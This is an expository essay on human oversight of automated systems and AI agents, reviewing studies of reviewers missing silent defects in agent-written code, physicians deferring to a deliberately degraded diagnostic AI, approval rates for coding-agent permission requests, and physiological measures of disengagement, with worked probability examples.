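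Whether it is acceptable to lose navigation skills by relying on satellite navigation depends on who is travelling. Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot reported in 2020 that people who had used it more had worse spatial memory when finding their way unaided. They retested 13 people three years later, and those who had used it more in the meantime had declined more. That sample is too small to settle whether satellite navigation weakens spatial memory. If it does, a city driver with a charged phone might gladly accept the loss, since getting lost will delay them only a few minutes. The officers of the Royal Majesty could not reasonably have accepted it on behalf of their passengers, who needed someone able to find the ship's position without the satellite receiver.

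An anaesthetist depends on a monitor that measures the oxygen in a patient's blood through a clip on the finger. Doctors cannot judge the oxygen level accurately by looking at the patient, so they lose little useful skill by relying on the monitor. They still need to recognise a false reading, for example from a cold finger or a slipped clip, and to keep the patient breathing by hand if the equipment fails. A hospital can leave some skills to specialists elsewhere in the building, but someone in the operating room must have these, because a patient without oxygen can suffer brain damage within minutes.

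## Approving an AI's work without evaluating it

Skilled people who work hard at a review can still miss a machine's errors. For example, a programmer might ask an AI agent to add a feature, run the tests, try the program on an example, ask the agent to check its own work, and then confidently approve the result. The programmer is not bored, and a count of glances or keystrokes would show plenty of activity. But if none of those checks could have exposed the agent's mistake, the programmer has approved the work without evaluating it.

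The programmer looked several times but missed the error because they looked at the wrong thing each time. Neither complacency nor a decline in vigilance describes this state well.

### How judging finished work differs from watching a gauge

A gauge has a normal range, so reading it is nearly the same as judging it. Someone reviewing finished work has no such range to compare it with, and has to think of what could be wrong, find evidence that would show it, and interpret that evidence correctly. A reviewer can read 300 lines of billing code carefully and never ask how it handles refunds. Reading the code twice as often will not help if they ask the same questions each time, so how often a person looks is a poor measure of this kind of checking.

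Mitchell and colleagues point out that long texts and programs often have no single correct answer to check against, and that agents produce intermediate steps faster than anyone can review them. The user also wants the agent to finish the job, which can conflict with their responsibility to stop it if something looks wrong.

Errors in AI-written work can also look like correct work, which leads reviewers to rely on other signs that it is correct. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. Some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Tests are good evidence about the behavior they cover, but if the agent wrote both the code and the tests, one misunderstanding can affect both. The tests are then not an independent check,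 just as the Royal Majesty's officers had no independent check when they compared the GPS with plots made from the GPS.

### An agent with silent defects

For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) first interviewed 12 regular users of AI. Some described long exchanges with an agent in which they approved steps and asked for fixes but cared only whether the final result worked. One called this "more of a discipline problem" than a lack of awareness, while another said that when busy they might not notice they were doing it.

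The researchers then gave 36 people who knew the programming language Python six short tasks each, in two rounds of three. An AI agent wrote the code. In each round it produced one correct solution, one with a visible failure and one with a silent defect. The visible failure made a set of automatic checks fail, with a comment explaining the problem. The silent defect broke one of the task's requirements but passed the checks. The code had to pass the checks before participants could hand it in, and the researchers warned them in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

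In one task, the program had to add up each gym member's charges, but the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the program would return the full charge instead of zero.

Participants fixed the silent defect in 10 of 36 tasks in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. The table shows where their checking stopped.

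| Furthest point reached | Silent-defect tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Made general checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Checked a specific risk, but not one that could expose the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In 37 of the 43 failures, the participant had gone beyond the required checks. The most important factor was whether they thought of something specific that might be wrong. Participants fixed the defect in 26 of the 40 tasks where they tested a particular risk, compared with 2 of the other 31.

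The second round supports this. Participants made extra checks in about 91% of tasks in both rounds, but they recognised the defect more often in the second. Between the rounds they had seen which of their first three solutions were wrong, and one said this made them suspect "a trap in the questions". People have much less reason for suspicion when their agent is nearly always right than in an experiment where two thirds of its solutions are faulty, so the higher rate in the second round may overstate how well they would do at work.

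Success also depended heavily on the defect. Nine of 12 participants fixed the billing error, but only one of 12 fixed an error that merged back-to-back classes into a single booking. The overall rate of 39% therefore depends on which defects the researchers chose as well as on the participants' checking.

Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Some participants probably missed defects that they lacked the skill to find, however engaged they were. The study found no relation between experience with AI agents and success, but with 36 participants it could easily have missed a modest one.

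The study had no group that reviewed code written by a person, and no group that wrote its own code. It shows that active people can miss defects in an agent's code, but not that they would have caught the same defects in a colleague's code.

### After a visible failure

Several of the people interviewed said that an obvious mistake had made them check more carefully. In the experiment, participants fixed the silent defect in 12 of 24 tasks (50%) when it came immediately after a visible failure, and in 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that the failure briefly renewed people's scrutiny and that a single success was enough to undo the effect.

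This fits Parasuraman and Manzey's feedback loops, in which failures make people more careful and uneventful periods make them less careful, but another result from the same experiment casts doubt on that explanation. When the silent defect came before that round's visible failure, participants fixed it about 40% of the time. If a failure raised their scrutiny and the effect then wore off, their success rate should have fallen back to about 40%, but it fell to 9%. The rise from 40% to 50% is also too small to distinguish from chance.

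The unusual result is the 9%, and it comes from only six people, who may have been weaker programmers or had harder tasks. Adjusting for task difficulty did not remove the difference, but no adjustment can make up for so few people. Dissanayake and colleagues call the finding suggestive.

### Perceived, behavioural and effective oversight

Dissanayake and colleagues describe what went wrong by separating three dimensions of oversight. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they have evaluated the work, which the researchers measured by asking them to rate their confidence and thoroughness. Behavioural oversight is what people visibly do to check the work, such as reading the code, returning to the requirements or running tests. Effective oversight is whether they find the defect and deal with it.

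In 34 of the 43 tasks with an unresolved defect (79%), participants still rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round, confidence averaged 4.30 when they had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they had not, so a manager who asked whether they were sure would have learned almost nothing about whether the defect remained.

Ratings of thoroughness were more useful, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings, perhaps because people use the scale differently. The sixteen participants who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves, on average, 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they fixed the defect.

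Participants' activity was also a poor guide to whether they fixed the defect. They spent about 62% of the time without typing on tasks where they fixed it, compared with 43% on tasks where they did not. Some may have been thinking or rereading the requirements during the pauses. Neither eye movements nor heart rate reliably distinguished success from failure, so an employer who monitored keystrokes or gaze could easily mistake a careful reviewer for an idle one.

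Successful tasks took 10.8 minutes on average, compared with 5.8 for unsuccessful ones. Someone who finds a defect then has to spend time fixing it, so this difference does not show that slowing people down would make them find more defects.

The measure of effective oversight counts only the outcome, so it is open to Moray and Inagaki's objection that a miss does not prove someone checked too little. A sensible reviewer with limited time may test the three most likely problems and miss the fourth. The measure also requires code with a known defect. In ordinary work, when a reviewer approves correct code, the outcome does not show whether they evaluated it well or not at all.

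### Doctors and an AI that got worse

Doctors who do evaluate the evidence can still defer to the AI. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal.

The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. In fact, they had set its advice by hand to be right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the second ten, 50% of the third and none of the last. In the last block, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a further sign that something was badly wrong.

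Half of the participants saw the AI's advice before they listened. The others listened and gave their own answer before seeing the advice, and could then listen again and change their answer. The researchers expected this second group to be better at rejecting bad advice.

Accuracy with the AI fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Because all the advice in the last block was wrong, 58% accuracy means that participants accepted 42% of it. Making a judgment before seeing the advice did not help overall. In the last block, participants who did this were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice first. Taken alone, this gap could be due to chance (two-sided p ≈ 0.09), but it does not support the expected benefit of judging first.

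The group that judged first also showed how well people did alone. Their first answers did not become significantly less accurate as the AI got worse. Schlicker and colleagues propose that oversight succeeds if the person and machine together either beat the machine or at least match the unaided person. In the first block, people did worse than the AI, which failed the first test. In the other three blocks, they did better than the AI but worse than they would have done without it, which failed the second.

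The programmers were overconfident, but these doctors became less confident in their diagnoses as the AI got worse, and their confidence fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Those who judged first became less sure even of their initial answers, although these were as accurate as before. They seem to have taken disagreement with the AI as a sign that they were wrong.

Deferring to the AI was reasonable, given what the researchers had told the doctors. Suppose a doctor is right 80% of the time, the AI is right 96% of the time, and their errors are independent. They will disagree in about 22% of cases, and the AI will be right in six out of seven of those. A doctor who believes the 96% figure should therefore usually defer when they disagree.

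Participants could have noticed the AI's decline by tracking how often they disagreed with it. A doctor who is right 80% of the time should disagree with an AI that is nearly always right on about two recordings in ten, but with an AI that is always wrong on about eight in ten. Someone who considers each case separately can make a reasonable decision every time and never notice that the AI has broken down. Only six of the 48 participants mentioned the decline without prompting, and 18 reported it when the researchers asked about changes in the system.

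The experiment does not separate the effect of the AI's errors in the last block from the effect of the mismatched pictures, which may have confused people. The blocks also always came in the same order. The AI's decline over 40 recordings was probably much steeper than most real declines. A slower decline might be harder to notice, although a hospital would have more time to detect it by comparing the AI's advice with confirmed diagnoses.

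### Saying "I don't know"

A reviewer who cannot tell whether work is right can decline to approve it. But when an AI offers people an answer, they may be less willing to admit they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested this in five experiments with 3,132 participants.

Each participant received six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, and could decline to answer any of them. Some could consult an AI, but the researchers chose questions that it nearly always got wrong. In the first experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while those who could consult it declined 6%. In a repeat using recorded wrong answers, the figures were 44% and 3%.

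In the other three experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money if they declined to answer. In the fourth and fifth experiments, every question came with a reminder of these terms. The fifth also showed the AI's answer automatically instead of on request.

| Experiment | Declined without AI | Declined with AI | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
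|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third, no money at stake | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Third, money at stake | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Fourth, no money at stake | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Fourth, money at stake | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Fifth, no money at stake | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Fifth, money at stake | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

With these payments, answering is worthwhile only for someone who is more than 50% likely to be right. In the fourth experiment, people without the AI lost about 3 cents on average over the six questions, while those with it lost about 36 cents. Money made people with access to the AI consult it less and answer more accurately, but they still declined to answer far less often than people without it. The researchers measured confidence only in the third experiment. When no money was at stake, it averaged 76 out of 100 with the AI and 30 without it.

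Some of the people who followed the AI would have answered correctly on their own, since the share of correct answers fell by well over half when no money was at stake.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the drop in "I don't know" answers cannot be sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the AI was nearly always wrong. But the participants did not know that. Chatbots answer many factual questions correctly, and the researchers found that newer models often got most of the study's questions right. Following the advice could therefore have been reasonable from a participant's point of view, even though the experiments establish that it led to worse results.

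For a similar reason, it is unclear whether the AI lowered people's standard for answering. People who look up a fact in an encyclopedia also stop saying "I don't know", because they now have evidence, even if the encyclopedia is wrong. To isolate the effect of AI, the researchers would need a comparison group that received the same wrong answers from a person or a book. They also note that nobody has tested whether the effect is as large when the AI is usually right.

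The result still matters for oversight because the AI's answer made people feel they knew enough. A reviewer who feels that way has no reason to look further or hand the decision to someone better qualified.

### How often people approve an agent's requests

By default, many coding agents ask for permission before running a command or changing a file. Reviewing the finished code cannot replace these approvals, because a command can delete data or read a password without leaving a trace in the code.

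Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of permission requests. The company published the figure to support its decision to replace most of these requests with an automatic check, so it had an interest in showing that people review them badly. A high approval rate alone does not show this, because if one request in 1,000 is dangerous and the rest are fine, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9% of them.

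Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they do not approve everything it shows them. But people may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, and they seldom have a preference about a routine command.

In a more informative experiment from the same article, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work with the agent in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. At some point in each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

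This looks like a decline in vigilance, or like testers learning that dangerous requests are rare. Part of it could also come from differences between testers, since those who click quickly will get through more requests. The testers also had less to lose than people at work, because they were not using their own code or a real project. Even so, 13.6% is very low for commands meant to be obviously dangerous.

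Some requests give people little to evaluate. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of trouble with agents and finds that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the script run whatever code it contains, which even a careful reader can't see from the request.

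Developers who carefully review an AI's code do not always review its actions as carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. A developer who did this only for harmless file reads, and studied every deletion, would count toward the 61%. More surprisingly, developers who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of worrying practices, approved actions without close review more often than those who did not. They may have been heavier users, who hear about more incidents and also face more approval requests.

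### Experienced users

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares Claude Code users with different amounts of experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with about ten sessions. A turn is one stretch of work between the agent's starting and stopping.

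Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each step, so they seldom need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work while they watch, and step in when something goes wrong. If this is right, the fall in approvals does not mean less oversight.

Developers also supervise in ways that do not show up in approvals or interruptions. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed set limits on the agent before it started, planned the work with it, watched it run and reviewed the result. A developer who lets an agent act freely on a copy of the data, with no access to the original, may be safer than one who approves each command on the real database.

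However, the rise in interruptions is weaker evidence of watchfulness than it seems. People who approve each step can stop the agent by refusing a request, but once they turn the requests off, they can stop it only by interrupting. Interruptions could therefore rise even if people stepped in less often overall. Turns may also be longer when the agent doesn't have to wait for approval. If an experienced user's turns contain twice as many actions as a beginner's, an experienced user who interrupts 9% of turns interrupts slightly less often per action than the beginner does.

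People also interrupt for reasons largely unrelated to errors. In Anthropic's sample, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The company adds that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which would need more input. Those who reach 750 sessions may also have preferred to let the agent work alone from the beginning, so the comparison is partly between different people.

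Fewer approvals could equally reflect complacency or weariness. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving rather than from growing trust.

Researchers could distinguish skilled supervision from complacency by testing which errors people catch. They could give experienced and inexperienced users the same tasks and have the agent attempt a few wrong actions, secretly made harmless. If experienced users have learned when to step in, they should stop at least as many of the serious errors as beginners do, and before the damage would have occurred, but they will stop fewer if they are complacent.

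Selectivity also helps distinguish skilled supervisors from complacent ones. Skilled supervisors should check actions that are hard to undo more carefully than those that are easy to undo, while complacent ones would let both through. An overall approval rate doesn't show this difference. A developer who approves 98 trivial requests unread and rejects two deletions after examining them has the same rate as one who rejects two of 100 commands on a whim.

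The existing evidence does not settle the matter. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people who often delegated work to agents were no better at fixing silent defects, which is weak evidence against the idea that use alone teaches people where to look. But those participants were reviewing finished code, not deciding when to interrupt an agent. Anthropic came closer to the right method in its experiment with hired testers, where it planted a dangerous action and recorded who stopped it, but it did not break down the results by the testers' experience with agents.

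## Can disengagement be read as a sign of overreliance

Planting errors to see who catches them takes effort and carries some risk in live work, so it is easier to watch the people supervising the machine. A manager who sees a wandering gaze, slow replies or a yawn may conclude that the person relies on the machine too much. Eye trackers and brain-wave headsets can now record such signs continuously.

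Disengagement does not by itself show overreliance. Disengagement means giving less attention and effort to the supervised task, for whatever reason. Whether someone relies too much also depends on the machine's reliability and the stakes, so an observer could know exactly where a supervisor's attention was and still not know whether it was enough.

### What the measures record

Asking people is the most direct way to find out whether their minds are wandering. In a thought probe, a question appears from time to time and the person reports what they were attending to at that moment. Critics object that people who have just made a mistake may blame it on a wandering mind, which would make mind wandering seem to cause errors it did not. In their drone experiment, Gouraud and colleagues tried to prevent this by scheduling the questions independently of events in the task and by letting volunteers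 report thoughts about their own performance separately from unrelated thoughts. Probes also interrupt the work, so they suit a laboratory better than a control room.

Ratings of mental workload are easier to collect, usually with a NASA questionnaire called the Task Load Index. *Theories and Methods for Labeling Cognitive Workload* lists several criticisms of it, including that it may not track changes over time well and that filling it in adds to workload. Low ratings are also ambiguous. The drone volunteers gave a simpler rating of mental effort, which was lower both when their minds had wandered and when the more reliable autopilot left them less to correct.

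Reaction time changes with attention and can be measured without relying on what people say about themselves. Somon, Campagne and colleagues (2022), in *Brain mechanisms of automated conflict avoidance simulator supervision*, note that mind wandering is associated with slower, more variable and less accurate responses. *The neurocognitive consequences of the wandering mind* describes an experiment in which a cue to a target's location made people respond faster only when they reported being on task. But measuring reaction time requires something for the supervisor to respond to. Someone watching a reliable machine may respond only twice in a shift, and an employer who added prompts to measure attention would also be changing the job.

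An eye tracker doesn't require the person being monitored to respond. It records fixations, when the eyes rest on one point, and saccades, the quick jumps between fixations, which together show how actively the person is looking around. It also records blinks and how far the eyelids are open, both of which change with drowsiness.

An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Pope, Bogart and Bartolome (1995), in *Biocybernetic system evaluates indices of operator engagement in automated task*, compared several ways of turning it into a single number and settled on

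engagement index = beta power / (alpha power + theta power)

Power is the strength of the signal within a band of frequencies. *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, by Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues, defines theta as 4 to 8 cycles a second, alpha as 8 to 13 and beta as 13 to 22. Researchers associate beta with active thinking and the two slower bands with lower alertness. If beta makes up 20% of the total power and alpha and theta 25% each, the index is 20 / (25 + 25), or 0.4. If beta falls to 15% and the others rise to 30% each, the index falls to 0.25.

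Pope and colleagues chose the formula by letting each of four candidate indices control how much of a set of tasks was automated. In some runs the system counteracted changes in the index, which should keep a good index stable, and in others it reinforced them, which should make a good index swing. This formula came closest to that pattern. The test shows that the index responds to switches between manual and automated work, but not that someone with a low index has neglected a check. When Bailey and colleagues used the index to switch a tracking task between manual and automatic, people's performance was not significantly better in statistical terms than that of others who received the same switches regardless of their brain activity.

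Later evidence about the index conflicts. The review *Applications of EEG indices for the quantification of human cognitive performance* treats a falling index during a vigilance task as a sign that engagement is deteriorating. But Bjegojević, Pušica and colleagues (2024), in *Neuroergonomic Attention Assessment in Safety-Critical Tasks*, found nearly the reverse among 60 people who responded to simple signals, sometimes while doing other tasks. The index was higher when they repeated the simple task at the end, after it had become monotonous, than when they first did it. A higher index also tended to go with slower responses. The index did not significantly predict how many signals people missed, but slow and variable responses did.

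Bjegojević and colleagues suggest that the index may reflect the effort of staying attentive. If so, a supervisor struggling to concentrate could score as high as one who is absorbed in the work. But they averaged the index over about five and a half minutes, so they could have missed brief dips just before a signal.

EEG can also record how the brain responds when a machine makes a mistake. Somon and colleagues found that 18 people's brains responded differently, on average, to a simulated autopilot's right and wrong decisions. This measure is closer to what an employer would want to know. However, the participants had to judge every decision, and an average over many trials does not show whether someone noticed a particular error.

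Interaction logs record what a person does to check the machine. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) used a simulated life-support system for a space capsule, in which an automated aid diagnosed faults. Participants had to click to reveal the readings that could confirm or contradict a diagnosis, and two to four readings were enough to verify most diagnoses. The logs therefore showed whether someone had looked at the necessary evidence before accepting the aid's advice. Unlike the other measures, interaction logs measure reliance directly, but they work only where checking leaves a trace, and a programmer who reads code on a screen may leave none.

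### Long waits and long sessions

If disengagement and declining vigilance affect the eyes differently, an eye tracker might show which of them is happening. Ficarella, Maille and colleagues, whose team included researchers from ONERA and Airbus, tested this with 12 volunteers in *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* (2026). For about 90 minutes, with a short break halfway, the volunteers supervised an autopilot on a simplified display of an aircraft's altitude, speed, heading and flaps. The readings drifted constantly, and occasionally the autopilot made a larger change to one of them that lasted three seconds. Volunteers had to press one key if the change went in the same direction as the previous one, and another if it went the opposite way, which counted as an autopilot error.

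The wait between changes ranged from 8 to 92 seconds. The researchers assumed that people would disengage more during longer waits, and used time on the task as a proxy for declining vigilance. They analysed eye movements in the four seconds before each change, when the display showed only its usual drift.

People responded more slowly and made fewer saccades after longer waits. The researchers' statistical model estimates that responses slowed by about a quarter of a second and saccades fell by about 10% from the shortest wait to the longest. After long waits people also made fewer, longer fixations and blinked slightly less. Over the session, by contrast, their fixations became shorter, and they blinked more often and for longer. The model estimates that blinks rose by about 60% from the first tenth of the session to the last. Eyelids also seemed to droop as the session went on, but people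 varied so much that this result is uncertain.

Blinks and fixations changed in opposite directions, so waiting and time on task probably affect people differently. It is less clear that waiting made the volunteers disengage, because nobody asked them what they were thinking about. Waiting may instead have made them less ready to press a key, as Ficarella and colleagues acknowledge. They also had to remember the direction of the previous change for longer, which could have slowed them down even if they were concentrating.

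The drone experiment adds to the doubt, because its volunteers blinked more, not less, when their minds were wandering, and their saccades and fixations did not differ detectably from when they were focused. If long waits made people's minds wander, the two experiments should have found similar changes in the eyes. The signs may depend on the task, in which case an employer would have to test them again before using them in a different job.

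Although people responded more slowly, they still judged about 90% of the changes correctly, and the wait had no clear effect on accuracy. But this figure covers only the changes they answered. According to the paper, people gave no answer to about 10% of the changes, although its total of 1,533 answers out of a possible 1,824 suggests 16%. Unanswered changes matter most for safety, and the accuracy figure does not show whether they were more common after long waits.

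The researchers also trained a program, called a classifier, to predict from each volunteer's eyes whether the next response would be slow or fast. At best it was right 56% of the time, against 50% for a coin toss. The advantage was too consistent to be luck, but an employer who used such a classifier to judge individual moments would still be wrong 44% of the time.

Even a perfect classifier of this kind would have predicted slow responses, not overreliance. The volunteers showed signs of disengagement because the researchers made them wait. They had to judge every change themselves, so they could not accept the autopilot's decision in place of their own.

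### The four premises

Anyone who infers overreliance from disengagement needs four premises:

1. Overreliance lowers a person's attention to the task.
2. Lowered attention shows in the signs that an observer can record.
3. Those signs seldom have other causes.
4. The attention the person gave was less than the situation warranted.

Overreliance often goes with less attention. The air traffic controllers who missed a conflict when their aid failed had looked at the radar less than those who caught it. But the doctors who accepted a failing AI's advice about heart sounds had listened to the recordings. Manzey and colleagues distinguish three ways in which people come to follow an aid's wrong advice: they skip some of the checks, look at contradictory evidence and discount it, or look at it without taking it in. In earlier simulation experiments they describe, between 21% and 75% of participants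 followed a wrong diagnosis, and most of those who did had not fully checked it. But an observer who watches only for inattention will still overlook people who study the evidence and then defer to the machine.

Lowered attention does not always show, either. Students who inspected circuit boards after a robot had checked them uncovered as much of each board as students who worked alone, but they found fewer of the defects the robot had missed. A record of what someone uncovered therefore cannot show whether they looked at it carefully.

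The weakest premise is that the signs of disengagement seldom have causes other than overreliance. Mackworth's volunteers had no automation to rely on, yet they missed more signals as their watch went on. Thackray and Touchstone's students grew equally bored whether or not they had a computer aid. Alcohol, lack of sleep and distraction by a phone can all produce the same signs. Tiredness may even reduce reliance, because some people compensate for it by checking a machine more carefully.

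Dehais, Lafont and colleagues (2020), in *A Neuroergonomics Approach to Mental Workload, Engagement and Human Performance*, describe another cause of disengagement. They separate engagement, the effort a person puts into a goal, from arousal, the body's readiness to respond. Someone whose mind is wandering is low in both. People can also withdraw effort while highly aroused, because they no longer expect to succeed. A plant operator facing forty alarms at once might give up on diagnosing the fault even if they don't trust the automation at all.

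None of the signs of disengagement shows whether a person gave less attention than the situation warranted, because that depends on the machine and the stakes. An ideal operator checks a more reliable machine less often, so some drop in attention is appropriate when the machine is good. Measurements of the person alone cannot show whether a drop is sensible or a sign of overreliance.

### Disengaged but adequate, busy but overreliant

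An operator can be disengaged without relying on a machine too much. For example, an operator might check a packing machine every 16 minutes, the best interval given its fault rate and the cost of a fault, and read a novel in between. By most measures this operator is disengaged, since their eyes are off the display, they would answer a thought probe with something about the plot, and they would rate the work as easy. But they are checking often enough, because more frequent checks would cost more than they saved.

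Real supervisors can come close to this. The runner-up in Cummings's drone experiment did nearly as well as the winner while regularly switching between the mission and other activities, and Gouraud's volunteers caught 92% of the better autopilot's errors even though their minds often wandered. In both experiments, problems stayed visible long enough for someone to return to them. The driver of a partly automated car doesn't have that much time, so the same habits would be dangerous while driving.

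People can also be overreliant while staying busy. The programmers who missed a defect in an agent's code were active throughout. They tested the code and felt confident in the result. The officers of the Royal Majesty plotted the ship's position every hour, and an interaction log would have made them look conscientious.

Strong engagement can prevent people from noticing that something is wrong. Dehais and colleagues discuss perseveration, in which people persist with a plan that no longer suits the situation, such as a crew determined to land in bad weather. They also discuss inattentional deafness, in which someone absorbed in a demanding task fails to hear an alarm. If the plan came from a computer, a crew that persisted with it would be relying too much on the computer while working as hard as they could. Measuring only their engagement would miss this overreliance, because they would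 score highly.

### What a sign is worth

An unreliable sign can still be informative, and we can calculate how much it should change an observer's mind. Suppose a supervisor relies on the machine too much in 20% of working periods. A sign of disengagement, such as a fixed stare, appears in 60% of those periods and in 40% of the rest.

In 100 periods, 20 involve overreliance, and 12 of those show the sign. Of the other 80 periods, 32 show it. The sign therefore appears in 44 periods, of which 12, or 27%, involve overreliance. Seeing the sign raises the probability of overreliance only from 20% to 27%, and a manager who treated it as proof would be wrong nearly three times out of four. The absence of the sign lowers the probability only to 14%, since 8 of the 56 periods without it still involve overreliance.

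The same calculation works for any sign if it uses odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is not:

odds after the sign = odds before × (rate of the sign with overreliance / rate without it)

Here the starting odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying them by the ratio of the rates, 60/40 or 1.5, gives odds of 0.375, which is a probability of 27%. The eye-tracking classifier gave weaker evidence than this. If its error rate was the same for slow and fast responses, it labelled 56% of the slow responses and 44% of the fast ones as slow, a ratio of 1.27. That would raise a 20% probability of a slow response to 24%.

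A second sign of disengagement adds little evidence if it has the same cause as the first. A long, quiet shift, for example, can cause both a stare and a yawn, and then seeing the yawn as well barely raises the probability of overreliance. If the two signs were independent and each had a likelihood ratio of 1.5, seeing both would raise that probability to 36%.

The starting probability matters as well. In a workplace where people relied too much in 60% of periods, the same sign would raise the probability of overreliance to 69%. An observer who inferred overreliance from it would be right more often than not, but mainly because overreliance was already common.

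The rates of 60% and 40% are assumptions, and none of the experiments on gaze, blinks or brain activity measured the actual rates. The ratio could even be below 1. In the 1993 experiments, people neglected an automated monitor when they had other tasks to do, but caught nearly every failure when monitoring was their only task. In a job like that, overreliance would be most common when people were busiest. If a bored look appeared in 40% of overreliant periods and 60% of the others, seeing it should lower an observer's estimate of the chance of overreliance from 20% to 14%.

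### Evidence that would make the inference sound

Better evidence of overreliance has to be much more common when people rely too much than when they do not. The table compares the stare with two other kinds of evidence, again starting from 20%. All the rates are invented for illustration.

| Evidence | Rate with overreliance | Rate without it | Probability of overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed stare | 60% | 40% | 27% |
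| A necessary check skipped | 80% | 10% | 67% |
| One planted error missed | 70% | 10% | 64% |
| Two planted errors missed, if the misses are independent | 49% | 1% | 92% |

A skipped check is strong evidence of overreliance because skipping it is an act of reliance. If verifying a diagnosis takes three readings and the log shows that an operator accepted it without opening any, nobody has to guess at the operator's state of mind. But the evidence is only sound if the required checks are reasonable. A company that requires far more checks than the job warrants will label operators overreliant even when they have checked enough.

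Planted errors show whether the checks work. They expose people who look at an error without noticing it and people who see contradictory evidence but discount it, neither of whom would stand out in a log. A single miss proves little, because even an ideal observer misses some errors. A fair test compares how often people catch the planted errors with how often they catch the same errors when doing the work without the machine. The planted errors also have to resemble the machine's actual errors, or the test will measure skill at spotting other kinds.

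Logs and planted errors are most useful together. An operator who skipped the check and missed the error probably relied on the machine too much. One who opened every reading and still missed it may have discounted the evidence, lacked the knowledge to interpret it or been too tired to take it in. The researcher would have to ask the operator how they interpreted the readings.

Comparing the same person with and without automation, at the same point in a shift, would help rule out other causes of disengagement. Observers could also look at whether the person checks the automation more after a software update, or when an error would do more harm. Someone who checks just as rarely when the risk is higher is more likely to be overreliant, even if they look alert.

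In some jobs, paying attention is itself the necessary check. The operator of the test car in Tempe had to watch the road continuously because Uber had left emergency braking to her. Looking at her phone was therefore neglect in itself, not just a sign of possible neglect. It is fair to call this overreliance, since she let the car drive unsupervised when it was not reliable enough to do so. The Northwest pilots were at least as disengaged, but they neglected work that the autopilot had never taken over.

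## Ways to keep people engaged, and how well they work

An employer with good evidence that workers rely too much on a machine can change what the workers expect of it, change their job, give them more reason to make an effort, or redesign the screen they use. Which of these helps depends on why the workers stopped checking. For example, rest will help a tired watchkeeper, but it won't teach a confident one how the machine fails.

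### Training with real failures

Employers often start by telling people that the machine can be wrong. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested whether letting people see it fail works better. They trained 24 engineering students to supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system, with an aid that sounded an alarm when something broke and diagnosed the fault. The experimenters warned all the students that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. For half of the students, the aid also stayed silent during two of the ten faults in training.

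In the test, the aid handled the first nine faults correctly, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the fourteenth. The table shows how many students failed to notice each missed fault and how many accepted the wrong diagnosis.

| Failure in the test | Students who had only a warning | Students who had also seen failures |
|---|---|---|
| First missed fault | 80% | 18% |
| Second missed fault | 22% | 18% |
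| Wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

Each group had only about a dozen people, but the gap at the first miss is too large to put down to chance. By the second miss, the students who had only been warned were doing nearly as well as the others, presumably because they had now seen a failure. The training seems to have taught little that a real failure would not have taught, but it lets people see their first failure in a classroom, where it harms nobody.

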